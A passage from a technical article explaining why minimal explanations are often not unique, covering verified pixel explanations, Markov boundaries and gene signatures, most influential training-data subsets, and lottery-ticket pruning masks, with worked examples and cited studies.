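A second pass would not usually remove the extra pixels, because the larger explanations are already minimal. The exception is when the solver cannot decide whether a pixel is safe to release, because VeriX then keeps it. With pixels processed in the sensitivity order, using a faster but less exact solver increased the average explanation for digits from 181 pixels to 331.

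A better-informed order can shrink explanations further. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, VeriX+, which calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if only one pixel varied. It first tests the pixels for which the score stays highest. This order reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 on one traffic-sign network, but only from 106 to 101 on a comparable network for digits. The researchers suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but finding the smallest ones would have taken too much computation.

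This approach is somewhat circular, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that. Their method has no fixed order. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards a different answer, then releases a batch of pixels with low limits, provided their sum is too small to change the prediction. After each batch, it recalculates the limits and tries again.

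On one traffic-sign network, FAME produced explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds on average, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. On another, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, at 333 pixels compared with 313. The user has one fewer setting to choose with FAME, but it still returns a single set. To ensure the set is minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues finish with a run of VeriX+, which again needs an order.

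A pixel is indispensable if changing it alone can change the prediction. Only indispensable pixels appear in the explanation regardless of the order in which pixels are considered. If there are none, every pixel in the explanation is missing from some other minimal explanation.

### Returning several explanations

Carter, Mueller and colleagues took a different approach in *What Made You Do This?* (2019). Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), can return several sets for one prediction. It counts a set as sufficient if the model's confidence stays above a threshold when a neutral value replaces every other feature. The procedure has three steps:

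1. Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest, until no features remain.
2. Restore them in reverse, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first sufficient set.
3. Set those features aside and repeat the process with the others, until what remains can no longer reach the threshold.

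The model's confidence determines the order, so the user does not have to choose one. However, this requires many more evaluations. For an image of 784 pixels, the first step needs about 308,000, whereas greedy removal needs 784.

The sets that SIS returns have no features in common, so finding two is enough to show that the explanation is not unique. If SIS finds only one, there may still be other minimal sets that share features with it. In the earlier five-component example, the minimal sets {a, b} and {a, c, d} share a. Once SIS has set aside a and b, the remaining components cannot produce the behaviour, so it would miss {a, c, d}.

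SIS also gives a weaker guarantee than a solver does. Bassan and colleagues took 100 images from each of three collections and checked whether the SIS explanation still guaranteed the prediction when the other pixels could vary slightly. It did for 22% of the digits, 6% of the traffic signs, and none of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. SIS isn't at fault here, because it tests only one neutral replacement, while the solver checks every permitted one. A set can therefore be sufficient by one reasonable criterion and insufficient by another.

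### Duplicated variables

Researchers often choose a dataset's variables by backward elimination, which is greedy removal applied to columns. Each time they drop a column, they retrain the model and compare its predictions with its earlier ones.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict infections from three columns: temperature in Celsius, temperature in Fahrenheit, and white blood cell count. The two temperature columns contain the same information, so backward elimination keeps whichever of the two it tests last. The choice gives no information about how important either one is.

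Some versions drop the least useful column at each step instead of following a fixed order. This doesn't solve the problem, because exact copies are equally useful. The choice between them depends on their position in the table or on random variation in training. Each relevant duplicated pair also doubles the number of minimal sets, so ten pairs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### The Markov boundary

In statistics, a Markov blanket of a target T is a set of variables that contains all the available information about T. Once the values in the blanket are known, learning any other variable does not change the probabilities for T. A Markov boundary is a minimal Markov blanket, meaning that it contains no smaller one. Adding variables to a Markov blanket always gives another Markov blanket, so the criterion is monotone.

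If a causal diagram describes the data and some standard assumptions hold, the Markov boundary consists of T's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because they can help to predict T once the effects are known. For example, suppose T is whether it rained last night, and one effect of rain is a wet lawn. A wet lawn is stronger evidence of rain if the sprinkler was off, so the sprinkler helps to predict rain even though neither one causes the other.

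The Markov boundary is unique if the data satisfy the intersection property. Let X, Y and Z be separate groups of variables, and let T ⫫ X | Y mean that X says nothing more about T to someone who knows Y. The property is:

If T ⫫ X | (Y, Z) and T ⫫ Y | (X, Z), then T ⫫ (X, Y) | Z.

Suppose that whenever X is useless given Y, and Y is useless given X, both are useless. Then the variables that any two Markov blankets share also form a Markov blanket, so every Markov blanket contains the same boundary.

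The two temperature columns violate the property. Each adds no information once the other is known, but together they are informative. The property always holds when every combination of values has some chance of occurring, but here most combinations are impossible, such as 37 °C with 50 °F. Simas's uniqueness proof fails for correlated inputs for the same reason.

Variables can be interchangeable without being copies of each other. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example with three genes, A, B and C, and a disease T. Both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries of T, although A and B do not determine each other.

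In a simplified version, gene A has four levels of activity, and the risk of disease depends only on whether A is in the upper two or the lower two. A also influences gene B, which is always in the same half as A but otherwise varies at random. Gene C responds to the disease. The exact levels of A and B can differ, but either one reveals the half, which is all that matters for the disease. Collecting more data would not show that one is a better predictor than the other, because A and B are equally informative about the disease.

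### Gene signatures

Cancer researchers ran into this problem when they began measuring thousands of genes at once. A gene signature is a set of genes whose activity predicts a disease or its outcome. One influential signature, published in 2002, used 70 genes to predict whether a breast cancer would spread.

In *Outcome Signature Genes in Breast Cancer* (2005), Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed the same data with the same selection method. They found that the selected genes depended strongly on which patients they used for the selection, and that many equally predictive lists were possible. Many genes had similar correlations with survival, and these correlations varied between groups of patients, so the ranking of the genes changed.

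This experiment changed the patients but not the removal order, so the differences could come from noise, non-uniqueness or both. Some researchers attributed them to small samples alone and suggested that a reproducible signature would require thousands of patients.

Statnikov and Aliferis designed an algorithm called TIE* to find all the signatures that predict as well as possible and contain no unnecessary genes. They prove that these are exactly the Markov boundaries. TIE* works as follows:

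1. Find one Markov boundary with an existing algorithm.
2. Delete a group of variables from the dataset, and run the same algorithm on the rest.
3. If the new set predicts as well as the first one, add it to the list.
4. Repeat with other groups until there are none left to try.

A simpler method deletes all the genes in each signature before searching for the next. Like SIS, it can find only signatures with no genes in common.

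*Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures* (Lytkin, McVoy and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated dataset with 1,000 variables and 750 observations. Every signature contains the gene X₁₀ and one gene from each of four groups of interchangeable genes. The groups have four, two, three and three members, so there are 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 signatures of five genes each. TIE* found all 72 and no others. The simpler method found only one, because all the others also contain X₁₀. Some pairs among the 72 share only X₁₀, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/9, or about 0.11, even though they contain the same information about the disease.

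Statnikov and Aliferis ran TIE* on artificial data that closely imitated real gene measurements, with sample sizes from 300 to 30,000, to separate true equivalence from noise. At first, the number of signatures with the best predictions fell as the sample grew, which suggests that some had seemed equivalent only because there was too little data to distinguish them. From 4,500 samples onwards, the number stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 after excluding signatures that contained a smaller one on the list. Small samples therefore explain part of the multiplicity, but many equivalent signatures remain even with far more data than most gene studies have.

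Some of this redundancy is technical rather than biological. Chips that measure gene activity often have several probes for the same gene, and standard data processing can increase the correlations between genes.

Lytkin and colleagues also applied TIE* to 112 gene profiles from volunteers whom researchers had exposed to respiratory viruses. An earlier analysis of the data had produced one signature of 30 genes. TIE* found 3,473 signatures, averaging 11 genes each and drawn from 57 genes in total. On patients from a different study, their average AUC was 0.92. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random infected person than to a random uninfected one. About 95% of the signatures performed comparably to the 30-gene signature.

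The figure of 3,473 probably includes many false ties, because the count on artificial data settled only with thousands of samples, and this study had 112. Still, the good results on new patients show that widely different signatures can all predict reliably. Statnikov and Aliferis found the same in six pairs of cancer datasets. Signatures that TIE* found in one dataset predicted about as well as expected in the other, which came from a different laboratory or type of chip.

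### When theory guarantees one boundary

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studies data with a unique Markov boundary. It uses 3,450 prediction tasks generated from random causal diagrams, each with 40 to 1,000 variables and 1,000 samples. Every variable has its own random noise, so no two are exact duplicates and all combinations of values are possible.

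Models generally did better with only the variables in the true boundary than with the full table. The median error fell by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps all the columns but shrinks their weights. It fell by 12% for TabPFN, a neural network already trained on millions of artificial tables, and by only 2% for the lasso, a linear method that drops columns automatically.

The full table contains all the information in the boundary, so the improvement comes from not having to learn that the other columns are useless. For ordinary linear regression with p columns and n samples, Wan and colleagues show that estimating the weights adds the following amount to the expected squared error, provided that the columns include the whole boundary:

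σ²p / (n − p − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. With 1,000 samples, 50 columns add about 5% of the noise variance to the prediction error, while 800 columns add about 400%. Adding columns to a good set can therefore make the predictions much worse. The Markov blanket criterion is monotone, but a criterion based on the accuracy of a model trained on limited data is not. In practice, backward elimination uses the second kind, so it isn't guaranteed to end at a minimal set.

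Finding the boundary from the data was much less successful. The most reliable of three standard algorithms worked on tables of up to 200 variables, but the true boundary helps most on larger tables. At 200 variables, ridge regression did better with the columns this algorithm selected than with the full table in 99% of tasks, but TabPFN did so in only 37%.

Wan and colleagues also found that many feature sets other than the true Markov boundary worked better than the full table. Omitting a variable in the boundary did more harm than including one outside it, but the researchers estimate that TabPFN could still benefit from a set missing up to about a fifth of the boundary. Anyone who judges sets by whether they improve on the full table will therefore find many acceptable sets, even when there is only one Markov boundary.

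### Equal prediction and causes

A signature can predict a disease well without containing any of its causes. In the example with genes A, B and C, no other set of genes predicts the disease better than {B, C}. But a drug that acted on B would not affect the disease, because B only reflects the activity of A. A drug that acted on C would not help either, because C is an effect of the disease.

Comparing all the signatures does not identify the cause. The signatures {A, C} and {B, C} share only gene C. Genes A and B appear in one signature each, so counting appearances can't distinguish them. Statnikov and Aliferis suggest that genes found in more signatures may tend to be closer to the disease in the causal network, but warn that this is not always true. Stability selection, which counts how often a method chooses each variable across random subsamples of the data, has the same limitation.

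Even if the Markov boundary were unique, we could not conclude that its variables cause the target, because it also includes the target's effects and the other causes of those effects. Wan and colleagues found that predictions became considerably worse when they kept only the direct causes and effects. A good predictor may therefore need variables that have no causal influence on the target.

To find out whether A or B causes the disease, a researcher has to change one without changing the other and see what happens, or know enough about the biology to rule one out. A list of equivalent signatures shows which genes to test, whereas a researcher who had only {B, C} would have no reason to look at A.

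## Which training examples is a result due to?

Researchers who study training data usually look for examples whose removal changes a result. The most influential set of size k is the set of k training examples whose removal changes a chosen result the most. The result might be a regression coefficient, the estimated effect of a policy, or a model's prediction for one test case.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found that dropping less than 1% of a sample can often reverse the sign and statistical significance of an estimated effect. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, cite one of their cases, a trial of small business loans with over 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households reverses the conclusion. Testing every group of 16 households to find such a set would take over 10⁴⁶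 years at one second per group.

### Three ways to search

The fastest approach, which Broderick and colleagues use, is to rank the examples by their individual influence and take the top k. An influence function estimates how much the result would change if one example counted slightly less in training. It needs only the already fitted model. The sum of the k highest scores is the predicted effect of removing all k examples.

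*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, 2022) proposes an adaptive greedy search. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the influence of every remaining example, and repeats. Unlike greedy removal, it discards the examples that matter most. The data determine the order of removal except when examples tie, but the search never restores an example it has removed.

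An exact search guarantees the best set of size k, but testing every possible set is feasible only for very small problems.

### A four-point example

Suppose a researcher fits a line through the origin to four points: A (1, 4), B (2, 2.95), C (2, 2.95) and D (1, −5.8). The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 10/10 = 1. The researcher wants to find the smallest number of points that must be removed to make the slope negative.

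| Points removed | New slope | Fall in slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| B (or C) | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| D | 1.756 | −0.756 |
| A and B (or A and C) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| B and C | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| A, B and C | −5.8 | 6.8 |

Ranking selects A and either B or C. It predicts that removing them will lower the slope by 0.333 + 0.317 = 0.65, to 0.35. The true slope without them is 0.02, which is far below the prediction but still positive.

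Adaptive greedy search also removes A first. It then removes B or C, which are tied, and the slope falls to 0.02. It needs a third removal to make the slope negative, although removing only B and C would have been enough. If it had started with B, it would have removed C next, because once B is gone, removing C lowers the slope more than removing A does.

The search starts with A only because A's influence is slightly larger than B's. If A were at (1, 3.8) instead of (1, 4), B would have the largest influence, and the search would find B and C in two steps. A small measurement error in one example can therefore change which examples the method attributes the result to.

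The greedy answer {A, B, C} is not even minimal, because the slope stays negative when A is put back. Testing whether each removed example can be put back would fix this here, but not in every case.

The criterion in this example is not monotone. Removing B and C makes the slope negative, but removing D as well leaves only A, which gives a slope of 4. So {B, C} is not a blocking set in the strict sense, and the guarantees for monotone criteria do not apply.

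### Amplification and cancellation

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why individual influences can mislead in linear regression. One reason is leverage (h), which measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself. For a line through the origin, an example's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all the examples. A's leverage is 0.1 and B's is 0.4.

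The true effect of removing one example is its influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h. For A, the estimate is 0.3 and the true effect is 0.3/0.9 = 0.333. For B, the estimate is 0.19 and the true effect is 0.19/0.6 = 0.317. The influence function therefore underestimates B's effect much more than A's.

The error can be enormous for an outlier. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. That point alone changed the slope to nearly 1. But the fitted line then passed so close to the point that its residual was almost zero, so its influence score was tiny and a different point ranked first.

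Correcting for leverage gives the exact effect of each single removal, but the effects still do not add up. Let Eᵢ be the effect of removing example i alone. Hu and colleagues show that the effect of removing i and j together is:

Eᵢⱼ = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) + hᵢⱼXᵢⱼ] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

Here hᵢⱼ is the cross-leverage, which measures how much the fitted value at one example depends on the other example's outcome. Xᵢⱼ combines the position of each example with the error of the other. If hᵢⱼ is zero, the formula reduces to Eᵢ + Eⱼ, so simple addition is correct.

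Amplification occurs when removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum of the individual removals. The hᵢⱼ² in the denominator contributes to this by making the denominator smaller. The clearest case is a set of c identical examples, each with leverage h. Compared with removing one copy, removing all of them multiplies the effect by:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

For B and C, the multiplier is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, and 6 × 0.317 = 1.9, as in the table. Removing B alone has little effect because C keeps the line in almost the same place. The multiplier grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, so a group of near-duplicates can dominate a result even if each one looks unimportant.

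Cancellation occurs when removing a group has a smaller effect than removing only part of it. For example, a least-squares line with an intercept through the points (0, −16), (0, 0), (3, 49) and (8, 0) has a slope of 1.32. Removing (3, 49) alone lowers the slope to 1, and removing (0, −16) alone lowers it to −1. Removing both gives a slope of 0, so removing (3, 49) after (0, −16) undoes part of the first change.

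Adaptive greedy search handles this case because it recalculates after each removal. Once (0, −16) is gone, removing (3, 49) would now raise the slope, so the search leaves that point in.

Hu and colleagues prove that the adaptive search finds the best set of at most two examples in one setting with cancellation. The outcomes of all but two examples must lie exactly on a linear trend, those two examples must cancel, and the more influential of them must belong to the best set. They have no proof for larger sets. For amplification, they prove that with groups of duplicates the search can start with an example outside the best set and never reach the best set, as happens when it starts with A.

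### How the searches perform on real data

A study by the economists Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga found that rugged terrain is less harmful to incomes in Africa than elsewhere, and attributed the difference to the slave trades. Kuschnig and colleagues tested how many of the 170 countries they had to remove to change the sign of the estimated difference. They had to remove 20 countries using ranking, but only five using adaptive greedy search. The Seychelles was the most influential country under both methods, but Lesotho's importance became clear only after the Seychelles was removed. Only two of the five countries found by the adaptive search were among the top five in the ranking.

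It matters which countries these are, not just how many. People settled the Seychelles only in the 1770s, and Kuschnig and colleagues argue that the slave trades probably had little effect there. This casts doubt on the explanation for the result as well as its strength.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on three artificial datasets and three real ones. In each dataset, removing no more than 1% of the examples could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Ranking by influence function failed to find such a set in five of the six datasets, and ranking by exact individual effects failed in four. Adaptive greedy search with exact effects succeeded every time. In a dataset of 65,539 mouse brain cells, it reversed the association between two genes by removing 172 cells. Both rankings removed about 655 cells without reversing it.

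The greedy search took 76 seconds on 75,000 examples with 50 variables, compared with less than a tenth of a second for ranking. Huang and colleagues could make the greedy search fail only with deliberately constructed data. But they counted any set within the 1% limit as a success, even if a smaller or quite different set would also have worked. Their results support using greedy search to detect that a conclusion is fragile, but not to conclude that the examples it finds are the only ones responsible.

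Searching from several starting points can help. *CohortHijack* (2026) reports a related experiment with a classifier that labels a biological cell partly from other cells in the same batch. Researchers tried to change the label by removing some of these companion cells, which are not training examples. The original greedy search changed 18% of the targeted labels, and a search from several starting points changed 24%.

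### An exact method for ratios

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that an exact search can be fast when the effect of removing a set is a ratio of two sums. For a line through the origin, let w be an example's x multiplied by its error (its actual y minus the fitted y), let c be its x², and let T be the total of all the c values. Removing a set S lowers the slope by:

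(sum of w in S) / (T − sum of c in S)

The numerator is large if the examples in S were raising the slope, and the denominator is small if they were also keeping the line from moving much. Ranking by w alone ignores the second effect.

They maximise this ratio with a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. It starts with a guess η for the largest possible fall in the slope. A set beats the guess if its ratio is greater than η, which is the same as:

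sum of (w + ηc) in S > ηT

The right-hand side is the same for every set, and the left-hand side is a simple sum, so the best candidate is the k examples with the highest w + ηc. The true ratio for that set becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. In the four-point example with k = 2, this takes three rounds.

| Guess η | Score of A | Score of B and of C | Score of D | Top two | Their true ratio |
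|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.9 | −6.8 | A and B (or C) | 4.9/5 = 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 3.98 | 5.82 | −5.82 | B and C | 3.8/2 = 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.5 | −4.9 | B and C | 3.8/2 = 1.9 |

The first round makes the same mistake as the ranking. The second gives more weight to examples with high leverage, so B and C rank above A. The method can drop A because, unlike greedy search, it chooses the whole set again in each round. When the set stops changing, no other pair has a higher ratio.

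Konrad and Kuschnig compared their method with a check of every possible set of up to three examples, on small artificial datasets of up to 50 examples. Their method found the best set in every trial, with more than 10,000 trials per design, while greedy search sometimes missed it. Their method also chose 100,000 examples out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds, about as long as greedy search took to choose 50 out of 10,000.

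They then used it on seven loan trials. Removing one household was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect, but with a different set of households. It did worse in a trial in Mongolia when the aim was to lower the estimate. The best set changed abruptly at one size, and greedy search could not switch to the new set because it could not put households back. The gap between its result and the largest possible effect then grew as the sets became larger.

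The method works only when the result is a single number with the right ratio form, such as one regression coefficient. If the analysis includes other variables, the researcher first adjusts the data for them and keeps that adjustment fixed while removing examples. Results from logistic regression and neural networks generally do not have this form and would need an approximation.

An exact answer can also be sensitive to small errors in the data or the adjustment. Konrad and Kuschnig note that if two sets have almost the same effect, such an error can change which set ranks first, while the size of the largest effect hardly changes. The size of the effect is then more reliable than the list of examples. Even a large effect may be unremarkable, because some set must always be the most influential. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2026), by the same two researchers, develops a test of whether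 the effect is larger than random sampling would produce.

### Flipping a prediction

In machine learning, the result to be explained is often a single prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. They suggest that people could use such a set to contest automated decisions, for example by arguing that the examples behind a poor essay grade were mislabelled or irrelevant.

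The experiments used logistic regression to classify text. In one case, the model wrongly labelled a positive film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have corrected it. Most sets of examples to remove were larger. For tweets represented by features from the language model BERT, the method produced a candidate set for 90% of test cases, and these sets averaged 569 of the 18,000 training examples. Retraining without the set flipped the prediction in only 68% of test cases.

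A simpler version of the method proposed larger sets, averaging 858 tweets, and removing them flipped the prediction in 73% of cases, so some of the smaller sets were too small. Yang and colleagues also warn that removing any one of several distinct sets may flip the same prediction. A person appealing a decision could then challenge every example in one set without knowing that removing another would also have changed the decision.

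Training the same neural network twice on the same data can give different predictions, so if a prediction flips after examples are removed, the cause may be the removal or just the new training run. Hu and colleagues reduced this noise in a small network for handwritten digits by averaging over five training runs. Sets found by an approximate adaptive search had a larger average effect than sets chosen by ranking, at every size they tried. However, averaging shows what would shift the average prediction of several networks, rather than what would flip the prediction of one particular network.

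Removing random examples is a useful control. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests image generators by removing the 2% of training images that seem most responsible for an output and then generating the output again. Removing random images reduces the similarity to the original output by about 2 to 3%, so only a larger reduction is evidence that the chosen images mattered more than random ones.

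*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much information the set provides about a prediction. The paper tests its methods by removing sets of different sizes, retraining the networks and counting how many correct predictions become wrong. It removes only examples with the same label as the test case. On small colour photographs, the methods did about as well as TRAK, an existing method that adds up individual scores.

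The same methods differed sharply in a test where Tailor and colleagues knew which examples were responsible. They added a small pattern to 50 training images in each class and mislabelled them, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. Their best method's top 50 contained essentially all 50 relevant images, while TRAK's contained fewer than one on average. A method can therefore be good at finding removals that flip ordinary predictions and still miss the examples behind a planted behaviour.

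Tailor and colleagues tested a series of set sizes and did not search for the smallest set. If removing 200 examples flips a prediction, 200 is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would flip it, which might be far smaller.

Their work also shows that greedy search is guaranteed to find a set with at least 63% of the maximum information when the set is used by itself, but has no such guarantee for the information lost when the set is removed from the full data. The difference matters for duplicates because one copy may provide nearly all the information, but a researcher has to remove every copy to remove that information.

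Faster methods for large networks often assume that effects add up. *STRIDE* (2026) avoids retraining by learning small adjustments to a network's internal activity that imitate the effects of training on different subsets of the data, and its training objective encourages these effects to be additive. Hu and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark for attribution methods makes the same assumption, so a method may score higher by ignoring amplification and cancellation.

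### Averaging over every order

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, removes order dependence by averaging over all the orders in which the training examples could be added one at a time. An example's score is the average change in the result when it is added. Two identical examples always get the same score, and the scores add up to the difference between the result with all the data and the result with none.

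In the four-point example, if the slope counts as 0 when there are no data, the scores are:

- A: 1.71
- B: 0.93
- C: 0.93
- D: −2.57

The scores add up to the full slope of 1. No order has a special role, and the tie between B and C no longer requires an arbitrary choice. But A still has the highest score, so someone who removed the top two examples would remove A and either B or C, and the slope would remain positive.

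Data Shapley divides credit for a result among all the examples, which may be the right approach when deciding how much to pay people for their data. It does not identify the smallest set of examples whose removal would change the result. In practice there are too many orders of the examples to try, so researchers estimate the scores from a random sample of orders, which brings back some variation between runs.

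Averaging over orderings also hides whether two examples are redundant or both necessary. If either is enough to produce a result, each gets half the credit, because whichever is added first produces it and the other changes nothing. They also get half each if the result needs both, since it appears only when the second is added. Removing one example eliminates the result only when both are needed, but the scores are the same in either case.

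## Does a network contain one winning ticket or many?

Removing weights raises some of the same problems as removing training examples, because researchers usually retrain the network afterwards. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained by itself from the same starting weights, becomes at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps. They called it a winning ticket because its connections happened to get starting weights that train well.

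The hypothesis requires only that one winning ticket exists. Frankle and Carbin suggested that large networks may be easier to train because they contain more combinations of weights that could be winning tickets.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

They found tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
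3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, usually the 20% closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough or its accuracy falls.

The mask is the record of which weights survive. After 15 rounds of pruning, about 3.5% of the weights remain. In LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, a ticket with 3.6% of the weights was as accurate as the full network.

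Training determines the removal order here, because the connections with the smallest weights are removed first. Suppose two connections can do the same job. Their weights end at 0.31 and 0.29 in one run, and at 0.29 and 0.31 in another run with the training examples in a different order. If the cut-off is 0.30, each run removes a different connection. In the next round the remaining connection has to do the job alone, so its weight will probably grow, and later rounds are unlikely to remove it. A tiny difference in the first round can therefore change the final mask.

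Unlike greedy removal, this procedure doesn't test the effect of removing each weight. A ticket is therefore not necessarily minimal, even if removing another 20% of its weights would make it less accurate.

One-shot pruning trains the network once, removes all the unwanted weights at once and resets the rest. This is fast but, like ranking training examples by influence, it ignores how removing some items changes the importance of the others. On LeNet, one-shot pruning preserved the full network's accuracy with as few as 5.2% of the weights remaining, compared with 3.6% for iterative pruning.

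Repeated retraining also gives small differences more chances to grow. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025), two pruning rules led to almost the same selection of weights when applied to a single trained network. But in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020), different rules led to different masks over several rounds of pruning and retraining, even from identical starting weights.

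### Five runs from the same starting weights

In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) tested whether repeated runs find the same ticket. They used a small network for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a similar one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and a larger network, ResNet18, also for CIFAR-10. For each network, they drew five sets of starting weights and ran the whole procedure five times from each, letting the order of the training examples and other random choices vary. Each set of starting weights gave ten pairs of masks to compare, for a total of 50 pairs per network.

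Overlap here is the percentage of one mask's weights that are also in the other, which differs from Jaccard overlap. If two random masks each keep 10% of the weights, any weight in one has a 10% chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is 10%. The expected Jaccard overlap would be about 5%.

When half the weights remained, most overlaps were between 45% and 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For smaller masks, the text and captions differ on how many weights had been pruned. The captions give 80%, 90% and 90% for the three networks, but the stated chance levels fit 90%, 95% and 98%. The pruning steps may have been counted from zero in the captions. The table uses the second set of figures. It shows only middle layers, because the first and last layers of the small networks have few weights and their overlaps vary widely.

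| Network | Weights kept | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap with randomness free | Overlap with randomness partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | About 10% | About 30–40% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 5% | About 5% | 10–25% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2% | About 2.5% | Mostly 0–5% | 2.5–25% |

Grosse and Backes also looked for weights that appeared in all five masks from the same starting point. If each run kept a random half of the weights, about 6% of each mask would appear in all five, and about 3% of all the weights would appear in none. In the small networks, the observed figures were about 7–10% and 2–3%, so there was little sign of a core of weights that every ticket needed.

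They then repeated the experiment with part of the randomness fixed, but did not specify which part. The overlaps rose well above chance, and accuracy improved slightly. In some layers, even masks for different tasks shared more weights than expected. A weight can therefore recur because the runs shared starting weights or random choices, not because the task requires it.

The overlap may not be as low as chance. The small networks had already lost accuracy at the levels in the table, so those masks were not winning tickets in the original sense. The result for half the weights avoids this problem, but many different masks could work under such mild pruning.

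Another reason is that weights that start large are more likely to survive pruning, at least in most of the LeNet layers Frankle and Carbin examined. Even a moderate preference for large weights should produce more overlap than chance. Suppose half the weights start large and half start small, and a mask keeps 30% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, or 20% overall. Two runs from the same starting weights would then share 25% of their masks on average, instead of the 20% expected by chance.

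In the Fashion-MNIST network, the rank correlation between starting and final weights was scattered around zero when randomness was not fixed, but was at least 0.65 when it was partly fixed. This is the most puzzling result and needs replication, because making runs more alike should not change how strongly each run depends on its own starting weights. The two experiments probably differed in some other way. For example, the earlier runs may not have started from the recorded weights, which would explain both the correlations around zero and the chance-level overlaps.

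Other work supports the weaker conclusion that the mask is not unique. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports that reshuffling the training data changes the mask even when the starting weights stay the same.

### When training becomes stable

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated when the order of the training examples stops affecting the outcome. They trained a network partway, made two copies, and finished training each with the examples in a different order. They then blended the two sets of final weights in various proportions. They considered the network stable if no blend's error rate was more than about two percentage points above the average error rate of the two copies.

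ResNet-20, a small image classifier, became stable after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. Their pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, after 0.8% and 5.5%. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. This suggested rewinding, a change to the procedure that resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values.

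Even when training is stable, two runs can produce different masks. The two networks can be close enough to blend well but still rank their smallest weights differently, and pruning removes those weights. Masks should agree more if the runs share the early part of training.

In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) found more overlap in a setting of this kind. They took networks pretrained on unlabelled images, then retrained and pruned them on a growing set of labelled images, using six different rules to choose which images to add. The six masks were identical after the first round, when the training data were still the same, and then diverged sharply. By the end, each mask kept 5% of the weights, and the Jaccard overlap was roughly ten times the chance level of 0.026. At that overlap, two masks share about 40% of the weights they keep, compared with 5% by chance.

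Tscheschner and colleagues suggest that the masks share a core surrounded by weights specific to each selection rule. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of Grosse and Backes, because the training data differed between runs and the method restored some removed weights in each round. Still, with an overlap of 40%, most of each mask is different.

### Moving a mask to another network

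Counting the weights two tickets share can make them look more different than they are. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged but moves the weights to different positions. Two networks with different starting weights could learn the same structure with their neurons in a different order, and their masks would then overlap only by chance.

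Grosse and Backes rejected this explanation for their tickets because no two pruned networks gave identical outputs. That rules out exact copies but not near copies, since separately trained networks would almost never give identical outputs even if they had learned nearly the same structure.

A more direct test is to move a mask from one network to another after matching their neurons. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained two full networks from different starting weights and paired the neurons that responded most similarly. They used these pairs to rearrange the first network's mask to fit the second. The table shows accuracy after training with rewinding and 90% of the weights removed.

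| Mask and weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with its original network's weights | 91.2% | 75.4% |
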